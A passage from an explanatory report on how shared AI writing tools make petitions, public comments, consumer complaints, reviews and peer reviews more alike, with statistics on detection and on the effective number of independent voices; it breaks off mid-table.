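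But that calculation covers only the writers. Thejaswi and colleagues note that readers may also benefit from variety, and no writer takes this into account. A resident may not care whether her letter resembles her neighbour's, but the council needs to know whether they have different reasons. The council would be best served by letters that are alike in layout and spelling but not in what they say, and a chatbot that writes the whole letter standardizes all three.

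People who write in a second language have the most to gain from help with wording, but also the most variety to lose. In the metaphor experiment, their unaided metaphors were more varied than those of native English speakers, and raters scored them about as highly. When GPT-4o supplied the ideas, both groups' metaphors became more alike, and the difference in variety between the groups was no longer detectable. When it only helped with explanations, the second-language writers' metaphors stayed more varied. But their ratings didn't improve, so they had little personal incentive to use AI in the way that preserved the group's variety.

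Dong and Yakura also let second-language writers work with GPT-4o in their own language and translated the results into English. The 37 percent or so who chose this produced the most varied metaphors of any group, though only slightly more varied than those of writers who worked in English. Because the writers picked the language themselves, it may not have caused the difference. If the pattern holds, a resident whose first language is Polish would do better to work out her objection in Polish and ask the chatbot only for a translation.

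## Petitions, public comments and complaints

Theories of monoculture have to assume how strongly a shared model influences its users. Change.org's drafting tool offers a chance to measure that influence, because it reached petitioners in the US, Britain and Canada in October 2023 and Australians only about ten weeks later. Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and used the delay to estimate the tool's effects.

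### A writing tool that reached Australia late

Change.org employees told the researchers that internal logistics had delayed the tool's release in Australia, so the delay was probably unrelated to Australian petitions.

Comparing petitions from before and after the launch would mix up the tool's effect with everything else that changed in 2023, including the spread of ChatGPT. Corpus and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the countries that got the tool and subtracts the change in the country that didn't:

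$$\text{effect}=(T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $T$ is the value in the US, Britain and Canada, and $C$ is the value in Australia. Suppose, in an invented example, that the typical petition grew from 110 to 175 words in the first three countries and from 105 to 115 in Australia. The tool's effect would be 65 minus 10, or 55 words.

The method assumes that, without the tool, petitions in all four countries would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researchers looked for signs that it was false. Before the launch, wording and signatures followed similar trends in Australia and the other countries. When the researchers tested a false launch date a year earlier, they found no effect. Perhaps the most convincing check is the word "implement", which appeared in fewer than 1 percent of petition titles before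 the tool. The share jumped to between 4 and 5 percent in October 2023 in the first three countries, and in December in Australia, when Australians got the tool.

The main analysis covers 277,496 petitions in English and leaves out the months in which Change.org was still testing the tool on some users.

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
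| Median length | 110 words | +55 words | +49 to +62 |
| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades | +1.2 to +1.8 |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.583 | +0.055 | +0.051 to +0.059 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 25% | −1.1 points | −4.1 to +1.9 |
| Petitions with at least 10 signatures | 38% | −4.65 points | −7.7 to −1.6 |

The average similarity before the tool was introduced is 0.240 in the 2025 version of the paper and 0.583 in the February 2026 revision, but the estimated rise is almost the same in both. The rise is therefore about 23 percent of the starting value in the 2025 version and 9 percent in the revision, which is a good reason to pay more attention to the comparison with Australia than to the percentage.

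The estimates describe access to the tool, but many people with access didn't use it. Corpus and colleagues trained software to recognise the tool's drafts. By mid-December it flagged 58 percent of petitions in the countries with the tool and 18 percent in Australia, where it was presumably detecting text from other chatbots and raising some false alarms. If 58 percent of petitions come from the tool, only about 34 percent of pairs consist of two such petitions (0.58 × 0.58). The same calculation gives 3 percent for Australia. If these pairs account for the whole rise, two petitions from the tool would be about 0.18 more alike than two others (0.055 divided by 0.31, the difference between the two shares). This is a rough calculation because it assumes that a petition from the tool resembles an unaided one as much as two unaided ones resemble each other, which may not be true.

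Because similarity scores go up with length, some of the rise probably comes from the extra 55 words. The 139,084 petitions on government and politics could help to show how much. They were already longer than average, and access to the tool didn't significantly change their length, though it did change their vocabulary and reading level. If similarity rose among these petitions too, length could not explain that rise.

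### One tool and one hidden prompt

In most studies of AI writing, researchers have to guess who used a model, which model they used and what they typed. On Change.org, everyone who used the tool got the same OpenAI model with the same hidden prompt, and neither changed during the ten weeks. These petitioners had different causes and no organiser. Petitions from Australia also show roughly what people would have written without the tool. The definition of correlated speech calls for this comparison, but researchers can rarely make it.

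When many people write with the same language model, replacing that model should change all their text at once. In mid-2024, Change.org briefly switched its writing tool to a different model, and petitions across the site became much shorter. To make a similar change, the organiser of a form letter would have had to write a new letter and persuade supporters to send it, whereas Change.org only had to replace one component, and the petitioners may never have known.

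The tool also seems to have spread American spelling. The share of petitions that software identified as American English rose in Britain, Canada and Australia after people there got the tool. When the researchers tried it, a request in another variety of English could produce an American draft.

These features make Change.org the clearest case of a shared source, but also an unusually strong one. Residents who write to a council choose between several chatbots and word their own requests, so their letters should vary more than petitions from a single tool. The estimates cover ten weeks in 2023 and the model used then. They also rely on one control country, Australia, so anything peculiar to it that autumn could distort them. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the US with a weighted mixture of Australia, New Zealand and India, which gave similar results for wording and outcomes.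 They had registered their plan for analysing wording and outcomes in advance, but added the similarity analysis later.

The results also don't show that petitioners took the same side or used the same arguments. The mix of topics barely changed after the launch, so people seem to have petitioned about the same kinds of causes as before. An embedding can't show whether two petitions about school buses now give the same reasons or only sound alike.

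### Better writing and no more signatures

The tool improved the writing, at least according to readers. Fourteen graduate students from outside the communities concerned rated 417 petitions from before and after the launch. Average writing quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43 out of 5, and average persuasiveness from 2.46 to 3.12. Yet petitions did no better at attracting support, and the share that reached ten signatures fell.

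The fall in signatures is the less certain of these findings. When Corpus and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the share of new users and the day of the week, the change was no longer statistically significant. They also followed 4,553 people who wrote two petitions. Among those who had the tool only for the second, the share whose petition got a comment within 30 days fell from 30 to 25 percent. But second petitions did worse in general, and the drop was not significantly larger than among people who never had the tool. The evidence that the tool didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

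Corpus and colleagues suggest that the better texts won no more support because the improvement may be superficial, and they found that petition titles became slightly less concrete. Readers may also have suspected that a machine wrote the text, although Change.org wasn't telling them about the tool at the time. Or people who put less work into a petition may feel less attached to it and share it with fewer friends. This could matter more than the wording, because most petitions get their signatures from people who follow a link from someone they know. The researchers had no data on sharing and couldn't test this.

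A related result matters more for a council reading many letters, because it shows that persuasive writing became a weaker predictor of public response. Before the tool was introduced, each extra point for persuasiveness went with about 2.4 times the odds that a petition would get a comment, compared with only about 1.2 times afterwards. Good writing had been a sign that somebody had thought about the cause and perhaps would work for it, but it became a much weaker sign once a tool could supply it to anyone.

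Change.org's AI tool didn't bring in more petitioners either. Participation stayed within the range the researchers predicted from earlier years. Change.org doesn't pay people to start petitions, and someone without a cause gains nothing from being able to write a petition quickly. By early 2026, though, some visitors to the home page could start a petition only through the AI tool.

### What models write about federal rules

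US federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and invite public comment before they make the rule final, and they must answer significant comments. Anyone can comment, and comments can change the final rule. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. In a sample of 1,000 links between comments and final rules, agencies had taken wording from the comment in 11 percent of cases where they modified a provision and in 26 percent of cases where they added one. A phrase that a chatbot gives to many commenters could therefore end up in a federal rule.

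Spangher and colleagues gave five models the proposals from 558 rulemakings and asked them to predict the public's comments. The newest model was GPT-5, from 2025. Another model then compared their predictions with 43,371 claims that real commenters had made. Each claim was one specific point about one part of a rule.

The models' comments resembled real ones in style and argument but mostly made different points. With a plain request, 18 to 30 percent of their claims matched something a real commenter had said about the rule. Their ways of arguing and writing styles matched far more often, roughly 65 to 80 percent of the time. Real commenters concentrated on a few provisions and ignored more than half of the proposal's provisions, whereas most models spread their comments across nearly the whole proposal.

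The table compares the claims of real commenters with those of one of the models, GPT-5 mini.

| Share of claims that | Real commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agency to modify the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose it outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Draw on experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

If real commenters used a model this way, an agency would receive many requests to clarify a deadline and very few comments explaining why the rule was wrong or how it would affect the writer's family. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the language of the proposal causes this. A rule full of section numbers and defined terms may lead the model to write like the lawyers and officials who use such language. They didn't test this explanation.

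The models wrote almost no opposing comments, but they had not been told which side to argue. A resident who asks for an objection will almost always get one, as the Swedish election study found. The figures are most relevant to people who paste in a proposal and ask for "a comment".

### Whose claims the models repeat

Spangher and colleagues conclude that models mostly repeat the claims of government and industry commenters, and rarely those of labor unions, advocacy groups or individuals, and that giving the model a persona doesn't change this. Their detailed results support a narrower conclusion.

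They looked at pairs in which a model and a real commenter had addressed the same point, and calculated how often the two took the same side:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{same}}{\text{same}+\text{opposing}}$$

GPT-5 mini agreed with government commenters in 65 percent of such pairs and with labor unions in 48 percent. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with industry in 68 percent and with unions in 61 percent. Four of the five models agreed with unions least when they had no persona. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the model that judged the pairs.

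But models can oppose a union's point without leaving it out. Spangher and colleagues checked how often the models' claims matched those of each group and found that every group got close to its proportional share. Averaged over ten sets of results, the figures ranged from 0.97 to 1.04, where 1 is exactly proportional. An earlier version of this calculation was misleading because unions' claims were concentrated in small rulemakings, where any claim is more likely to find a match.

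Unions' low scores may also have little to do with AI. Three-quarters of their claims were about safety, where the models' default position was relatively unsympathetic. Other human commenters didn't often share unions' positions either. In a rough comparison, claims by people who had commented on different rules from the same agency agreed with unions 14 percent of the time and with other groups 23 to 36 percent of the time. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models were no more opposed to labor than other commenters were, and that they tended to side with the median commenter. That is still a problem for an agency that wants to hear from a minority, because a member of the minority who uses a model may get the majority's view.

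Personas did little to solve this. The researchers had each model write in turn as an industry representative, a union, an advocacy group, an expert body, a government body, a law firm and an individual. The models covered more of the real claims, but mainly because most of them wrote three to six times as many of their own. The share of their claims that matched a real one rose by at most 2.2 points. A model writing as a union was barely more likely to reproduce the claims of actual unions than chance would predict. Persona prompts could change which side GPT-5 took on the issues, but they gave it little of the group's knowledge.

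Supplying facts worked better. When the researchers gave GPT-5 evidence that people had cited in comments on other rules, the share of its claims that matched a real one rose from 18.1 to 24.7 percent. A nurse who tells a chatbot only that she is a nurse will probably get a general comment about patient safety. If she describes what happened on her ward, the model can use details it couldn't have guessed.

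DOCKET shows what models write on request, not what commenters filed. Spangher and colleagues didn't try to identify which of the 42.3 million comments came from language models. The benchmark is closest to the case of someone who submits a model's draft unedited. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. If such a tool also favours procedural points, it could drop the few personal ones that remain.

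### Copied templates and model drafts

Mass comments were a problem for agencies long before chatbots. The largest group of near-identical comments in DOCKET contains about 98,000, all sent to the Department of the Interior during its 2017 review of national monuments. The 424 groups with more than 1,000 near-identical comments each make up 20 percent of the 10.8 million comments from the government's main comment site.

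Software finds such groups by comparing short runs of words. It lists every run in each text and divides the number of runs that two texts share by the number that appear in either one. This is their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Spangher and colleagues used MinHash, which quickly estimates how much two texts' lists of word runs overlap without comparing the full lists. Suppose one letter to the council reads "Please reject the bypass because it will bring lorries past the school", and a supporter copies it but changes "school" to "church". Each letter has ten runs of three words, and nine of them match. The two letters contain 11 different runs in total, so the overlap score is 9 out of 11, or 0.82, and the software would probably group the letters together.

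Suppose a chatbot writes "I urge you to oppose the bypass, which would send lorries past our school." This letter makes the same argument against the same road as the first, but the two share no run of three words, so the score is 0 and the software would treat them as unrelated.

| | Copied template | Model drafts |
|---|---|---|
| What the texts share | Whole sentences, often word for word | Arguments, order and tone, with stock phrases here and there |
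| Who supplied the words | An organiser, a firm or someone online | The model, afresh for each user |
| What software for finding duplicates does | Groups the copies together | Usually leaves each draft on its own |
| What would reveal the source | The original letter | A sudden change across many texts when the provider changes the model |

The table describes the pure cases, but there are also mixed ones. Some campaigns already use software that shuffles sentences and swaps synonyms, and a firm could have a model reword one template for each of its customers. The results would look like independent model drafts, although the firm had organised them all. A chatbot may also have learned a popular template from the web and reproduce parts of it for someone who has never seen the original. Nearly three-quarters of the comments in the sample matched no other, but this does not show that their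 authors all wrote alone.

### Six million complaints

Templates and drafts are especially hard to tell apart in complaints about financial companies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, collects these complaints and sends most of them to the companies for a reply. The growth figures in the table come from the totals in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

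| Year | Complaints | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

About 5.8 million of the complaints in 2025, or 88 percent, concerned credit reports and similar consumer reports. Lenders use these records of a person's borrowing to decide whether to lend, so removing a bad entry can be worth a lot of money.

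The CFPB blames part of the increase on language models and on AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks such as submitting a form. It says they "empower bad actors to flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions". It also names credit-repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit records, and social media influencers who encourage followers to complain. More people are submitting complaints, and more of them are returning to complain again. The CFPB doesn't estimate how much each factor contributes.

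The timing is consistent with language models playing a role but doesn't establish that they did. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so something else was already driving them up. Growth then slowed and accelerated again in 2024. Differences between products are more informative. In 2025, monthly complaints about credit reporting were 182 percent above the average of the previous two years. Complaints about general-purpose credit cards were up 38 percent, and those about checking accounts 69 percent, partly after the bureau announced several enforcement cases. A customer with a credit card problem can use a chatbot as easily as someone disputing a credit report, so if easier writing were the whole explanation, the increases should have been more similar. The gap suggests that the money at stake and the credit repair businesses matter a great deal, perhaps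 because they give people a reason to use the new tools.

Change.org gave people a much faster way to write petitions, and the number of petitioners stayed about the same. When text is easy to produce, its volume seems to surge only where someone benefits from sending more of it.

The totals also overstate the number of people who complained. A person can complain about up to four companies in one visit to the complaint form, and someone with an error on their credit record may well name all three national credit bureaus. Of the 5.8 million complaints, 5.1 million were about those three.

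Companies returned about 302,200 complaints as duplicates, which the CFPB leaves out of the total, but this figure doesn't measure template copying. A duplicate here is a second complaint about something the company has already answered, not the same text from two different customers. One detail in the CFPB's summary suggests some copying. Many people who disputed a debt asked for the original "wet ink" contract, a phrase that so many strangers probably didn't choose independently. They could have found it in a template, heard it from an influencer or got it from a chatbot that had learned it from either.

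Companies closed 40 percent of complaints about credit reporting with some relief other than money, such as correcting a record. This is evidence against the view that most of these complaints are spurious, though companies have used this category inconsistently and some credit-repair firms dispute accurate entries. Companies also returned about 469,800 complaints on suspicion of fraud, but a single credit bureau returned more than 90 percent of them, so the total may reflect how that bureau handles complaints more than how many were fraudulent.

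### Changes to the complaint portal

The CFPB has responded by making it harder to complain. It says people who create an account must now confirm both an email address and a mobile phone number. The form makes it clearer that anyone who complains on another person's behalf must disclose it. In a notice, the CFPB tells people to dispute errors with the credit bureaus before complaining to it, and it is considering whether to let the bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't. It also plans to check postal addresses.

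Requiring senders to confirm a phone number makes it harder for one person to invent a thousand customers. It does less to stop a credit-repair firm with a thousand real customers, since the firm can ask each of them for the code. The disclosure rule is aimed at such firms but depends on their honesty. Neither measure would stop a person with a real grievance who asked a chatbot to describe it, and neither should, because the complaint is authentic and nobody organised it.

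The dispute-first notice, by contrast, applies to everyone. It could greatly reduce the number of complaints without separating genuine ones from spurious ones. Someone with an error on their record and little time may give up, while a firm that files complaints as a business can send the required dispute and then file its complaint.

### Letters with an organiser

Opponents of a proposed air-quality rule in Southern California used CiviClick, a platform for running advocacy campaigns, to send more than 20,000 comments against it. Comments that nobody organised can look similar, but here the organisers had picked both the target and the side.

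Organising letters is a normal part of politics, and 20,000 people who agreed to send one would be 20,000 real opponents, so what matters is whether they agreed. In a later case in the San Francisco Bay Area, people disowned letters that carried their names. Those letters belong with fake accounts rather than form letters, whatever software produced the text. People also used false names before language models existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million submissions on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Most came from organised campaigns, and investigators later found that at least some were automated or falsely attributed.

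An agency that suspects false names doesn't need to study the prose. It can contact a random sample of the people named and ask whether they sent the message. If 5 percent of the names on a large batch are false, the chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95$$

This assumes that everyone replies truthfully, but some people will have forgotten, and others will ignore an unexpected call from a government office.

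An agency that asked people whether they had sent the messages under their names would expose invented senders, but it couldn't tell a supporter who signed a form letter from a resident who used a chatbot, because both would say yes. To tell them apart, it would also have to ask who suggested that they write.

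## Social media posts and reviews

An agency can phone the people who sent it comments and ask how they came to write them, but researchers who study millions of posts have to work from the text. They compare writing from before and after chatbots became available, or use software to guess whether a language model wrote it. Neither method shows how any one person used a chatbot.

### Published writing before and after ChatGPT

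Sourati and colleagues also analysed writing that people had published, in the same study in which they had models rewrite people's texts. The study draws on more than 880,000 texts, including essays and political speeches, but only three collections show a change over time. These are 318,490 stories from a creative writing forum on Reddit, 379,583 local news articles from the site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. All three start in January 2018. The news articles end in November 2023 and the other two collections end in November 2024.

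For each month, the researchers measured how much the texts varied in complexity, using the same score as in the rewriting experiments. They then fitted a trend that could jump when ChatGPT came out and change slope afterwards. The variation among abstracts was already shrinking, and after the release it shrank nearly three times as fast. Among stories, it had been roughly level and began to fall. Among news articles, it had been growing slightly, but it dropped sharply at the release and then kept falling. Unlike the results of the rewriting experiments, these slopes can't be converted directly into a percentage of variety lost.

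Sourati and colleagues also estimated how much of each month's text a model had written, and tested whether that share helped predict later variation. It did for abstracts and stories but not for news. The test on stories fitted about 40 coefficients to 63 months of data, which makes a chance result more likely.

Even a reliable prediction wouldn't prove that models caused the change. Change.org's tool reached Australia late, which gave researchers a comparison group, but ChatGPT became available to nearly all the writers in these collections at once. A forum's users, topics and rules also change over the years.

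Some trends began too early for models to have started them. Kosch and colleagues found that words in CHI conference papers were getting longer before researchers could have used chatbots to write. A study that compared only the years on either side of ChatGPT's release would have attributed all of this change to models. Kosch and colleagues think models sped it up. It is reasonable to think the same of the changes in the stories and abstracts, because the rewriting experiments show that models can reduce this kind of variation.

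### How many posts come from a model

The newest estimates come from companies that sell software for detecting machine-written text. In *Scrolling through ghosts*, Cui (2026) reports that a browser extension from one of them, GPTZero, has scanned 43 million social media posts since mid-July 2026 and flagged more than 18 percent as AI. On LinkedIn, it flagged 42 percent. That share had been about 30 percent in March, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026).

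Pangram, a competitor of GPTZero, published similar figures in July. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) used data from people who had installed Pangram's extension and agreed to share their results. The sample was 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit (reported by PPC Land). Pangram flagged 13.8 percent of them (quoted from the report in the blog post *As social networks fill up with AI slop*).

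Longer posts were more likely to be flagged for AI use. Among posts of more than 250 words, about a quarter were flagged overall, with 41 percent on LinkedIn, about a third on X and a tenth on Reddit and Substack, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Replies on Reddit were 98 percent human-written, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

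The overall figure depends heavily on which sites the extension's users visit. LinkedIn accounted for a third of Pangram's posts but 62 percent of the flagged ones, which implies that the detector flagged about 26 percent of posts on LinkedIn and 8 percent on the other four sites together. If LinkedIn had accounted for only a tenth of the posts, the overall share would have been just under 10 percent. Both companies also measured the social media feeds of people who had chosen to install an AI detector, and those feeds may differ from other people's.

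In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 Reddit forums over an earlier period, 2022 to 2024, and found much less machine-written text. To avoid false positives, they counted a text only if the detector's confidence was at least 99 percent, and they excluded short texts, which removed about three-quarters of the comments. Machine-written text was marginal overall, but it reached 8.5 percent of the remaining comments in a forum for teenagers in February 2023. In the US politics forum, probably the closest of these to letters about a bypass, it did not exceed 1.3 percent in any month.

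These figures don't show whether a person or a program posted each text. La Cava and colleagues found that a small fraction of users often accounted for much of the machine-written text. These accounts could belong to keen chatbot users or be automated. On LinkedIn, too, one flagged post may come from a nurse who asked a chatbot to tidy up her thoughts, which is clearly ordinary speech, while another may come from a marketing firm's scheduling software, which is harder to classify.

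### What a detector's percentage means

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be predictable. Others are models trained on examples of human and machine writing. Both kinds produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as machine-written.

Two kinds of error then distort the result. If $p$ is the true share of machine-written texts, $s$ the fraction of them that the detector catches and $f$ the fraction of human texts that it wrongly flags, the share it reports is

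$$q=p\,s+(1-p)\,f$$

The table shows an invented detector that catches 80 percent of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 2 percent of human ones.

| True share of machine-written texts | Share the detector reports | Share of its flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 71% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 18% |
| 40% | 33.2% | 4% |

This detector reports nearly three times the true share of machine writing when that share is low, and understates it when it is high. Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true share, $p$. For example, if the detector reported 18 percent, the true share would be about 20.5 percent.

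Detectors' error rates are hard to know because they vary with the kind of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Binoculars, the detector that Sourati and colleagues had used, on text in languages other than English and found that it caught only 15 percent of the machine-written examples. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that detectors could separate human and machine text in Reddit posts but only partly in comments. The researchers declined to estimate what share of posts came from machines.

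Detectors may also misclassify some writers more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old detector on 59,947 Reddit posts and found that it flagged 1.9 percent of those by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of the others. The difference is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written.

A detector can also flag a text whether a model wrote all of it or only edited it. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, a study of peer reviews, Gusev (2026) found that a detector flagged every review in a set that a model had written from scratch, but also 39.5 percent of human reviews that a model had only polished. A resident who wrote her own post and had a chatbot fix the grammar may therefore be counted in the same statistic as a bot.

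Visokay and colleagues corrected for detection errors. They estimated false alarms from web pages published before 2022, when hardly any text was machine-written, and misses from texts of known origin. They concluded that about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Fortune (2026) reports that a Pew Research Center study found significant signs of AI authorship in only 10 percent of 10,000 pages from July 2026. Pew looked only at English pages, where Visokay and colleagues found machine text to be more common, so this should have raised its figure. The two studies used different detectors and definitions, and only Visokay and colleagues corrected for errors. Estimates for social media posts, which are shorter than most web pages, are unlikely to be more reliable than these.

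### Reviews of products and services

Shops and restaurants depend on reviews, so they have a strong reason to fake them. These fakes are hard to tell from reviews that real customers wrote with a chatbot's help. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could tell model-written fake reviews from real ones on Amazon. Short reviews add to the difficulty, since about a tenth of the real ones had fewer than four words and the detector Pangram doesn't count posts under 50 words.

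Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, used no AI-text detectors in their study of 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. They compared verified reviews, which are linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, with unverified ones just before and after OpenAI released new models or cut prices. In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative than verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The shift was modest, and the new models accounted for most of it.

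Lerman and colleagues think companies most likely used the models to attack competitors. If so, the finding is about organised deception, not customers who happen to share a chatbot. But an unverified reviewer can also be a real customer with a complaint, and the lack of a clear response to price cuts is consistent with this explanation. The cuts applied to bulk access to the models through software, which would matter to someone producing thousands of fake reviews but not to a customer using a chatbot. Trustpilot also removes about 6 percent of reviews as fake, and it may catch more fake praise than fake attacks.

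The study can't establish what share of reviews a model wrote. Lerman and colleagues describe the wider evidence as inconsistent, partly because many studies use reviews that researchers generated themselves. They cite work in which machine-written reviews were easier to read but less specific and less emotional, and other work in which such reviews gave higher ratings, the opposite of the pattern on Trustpilot.

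There is little evidence about genuine customers who use AI to help write reviews. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* doesn't measure how alike their reviews are, or whether readers trust them less. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) comes closer by simulating such customers. The researchers asked a GPT model to make real hotel reviews coherent and consistent with their star ratings. This instruction could remove useful detail, such as a four-star guest's complaint about the lift. Like the other rewriting experiments, the simulation doesn't show what guests would actually post.

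The Change.org results suggest that a built-in drafting tool would make a review site's reviews longer, more polished and more alike. They are weaker evidence of whether shoppers would still find the reviews useful, because people sign petitions for different reasons than they value reviews. A site could test this by giving the tool to a random half of its customers and comparing the two sets of reviews.

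### Three reviewers and one paper

The evidence from scientific peer review is much clearer. Conferences ask several researchers to read the same paper separately, so that each can catch problems the others miss. The organisers recruit these reviewers, so automated accounts are unlikely to explain similarities between their reviews.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. For the 2026 conference, it let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Pangram, a company that makes an AI-text detector, then checked the reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector classified 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully machine-written, and more than half as having had some help from AI. Emi works for Pangram, but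 the company also tested the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classified none of them as fully machine-written.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 of the machine-written reviews with human reviews of the same papers, all about language models. The machine-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. The abstract describes the gap as a full point, which doesn't match these averages. Differences in paper quality can't explain the gap, but reviewers who let a model write their reviews may also be more lenient.

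The two kinds of review also stressed different things, based on a model's labels of the strengths and weaknesses in each. Human reviewers were 58 percent more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32 percent more likely to discuss its relevance. Machine-written reviews were 136 percent more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results, and 84 percent more likely to comment on whether the method would work at a larger scale.

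Machine-written reviews were also slightly more alike. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured the similarity between reviews of different papers. The average was 0.486 among fully machine-written reviews and 0.467 among the rest. The researchers also had Claude and GPT-5.1 review 60 papers, and the similarity was much higher, at 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.470 for the real reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while no comparable phrase in the real reviews appeared for more than 1 percent. The gap is probably smaller among the conference reviews because reviewers use different models and prompts, and because many reviews in the comparison group were written with some AI help.

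Whole-text similarity can't show whether two reviewers made the same criticism. Gusev therefore used a language model to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises seven problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is one-seventh, or about 14 percent.

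| Reviews of the same paper | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two reviews | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Overlap between two reviews that the detector didn't flag | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Problems raised in each review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Different problems raised by three reviews together | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems added by a third review | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The overlap nearly doubled in a year, but three reviewers together found 95 percent as many different problems as before, so a third reviewer is still well worth having.

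Among reviews of the same paper, two flagged ones overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 4.5 points in 2026 and 2027. A shared style could make criticisms look more alike than they are, so Gusev had a model rewrite older human reviews while keeping their content. This raised the overlap by less than one point, so most of the gap seems to come from what the reviewers criticised.

Overlap also grew by 3.7 points between unflagged reviews, so flagged reviews don't account for the whole rise. Perhaps some reviewers took ideas from a model and wrote them up themselves, which a detector would miss. The study can't show that models caused either increase, and it relies on language models to find and match the criticisms. Repeating the analysis with three other models on a smaller sample also showed a rise between the two years.

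*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that assigned reviewers for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, to different rules. Some could not use language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Scores and acceptance rates were almost identical under the two rules, but reviews were 5.5 to 7 percent longer when reviewers were allowed some help.

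This is consistent with the higher scores at ICLR, because neither rule at ICML let reviewers have a model judge the paper. Reviewers also broke both rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5 percent of those with limited permission admitted a use that it didn't cover. Pangram's detector classified 52 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written, and 37 percent of those under the looser rule. Because the share of reviews that had help differed by only 15 points, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one at ICLR.

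## How much a count of correlated voices tells the reader

Writing to the council takes some effort, so each letter suggests that its sender cares about the bypass, and perhaps that a few neighbours who didn't write feel the same. Similar letters can look like even stronger evidence. If ten residents who have never spoken to each other report that the same corner floods, the council can be fairly sure it does, because ten people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

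If ten people write to a council about a flood they all read about in the local newspaper, the council has only one independent report. A shared language model can have the same effect. It also makes a letter weaker evidence that its writer made an effort. On Change.org, for example, good writing became a poorer guide to public response once a tool could produce it.

### The effective number of independent voices

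Survey researchers met this problem long before chatbots. Interviewing 50 people on one street is cheaper than interviewing 50 people across the country, but neighbours tend to be alike, so their answers are a poorer guide to national opinion. The usual correction, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as $n$ equally correlated ones:

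$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the opinions of any two people in the group. It is 0 if their opinions are independent and 1 if they always agree. Suppose half of all people oppose new bypasses, and each town has its own newspaper, which influences its readers. Two people from different towns will agree half the time. Two people from the same town will agree 55 percent of the time if $\rho$ is 0.1, and 50.5 percent of the time if it is 0.01.

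The formula comes from the uncertainty of an average. If single opinions have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent ones has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Correlation multiplies this variance by $1+(n-1)\rho$, because each opinion partly overlaps with the $n-1$ others. The effective number is the number of independent opinions whose average would have the same variance.

With 20,000 messages and $\rho$ at 0.01, the result is 20,000 divided by 200.99, or about 100. With $\rho$ at 0.1, it is about 10.

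| Messages | $\rho=0.001$ | $\rho=0.01$ | $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
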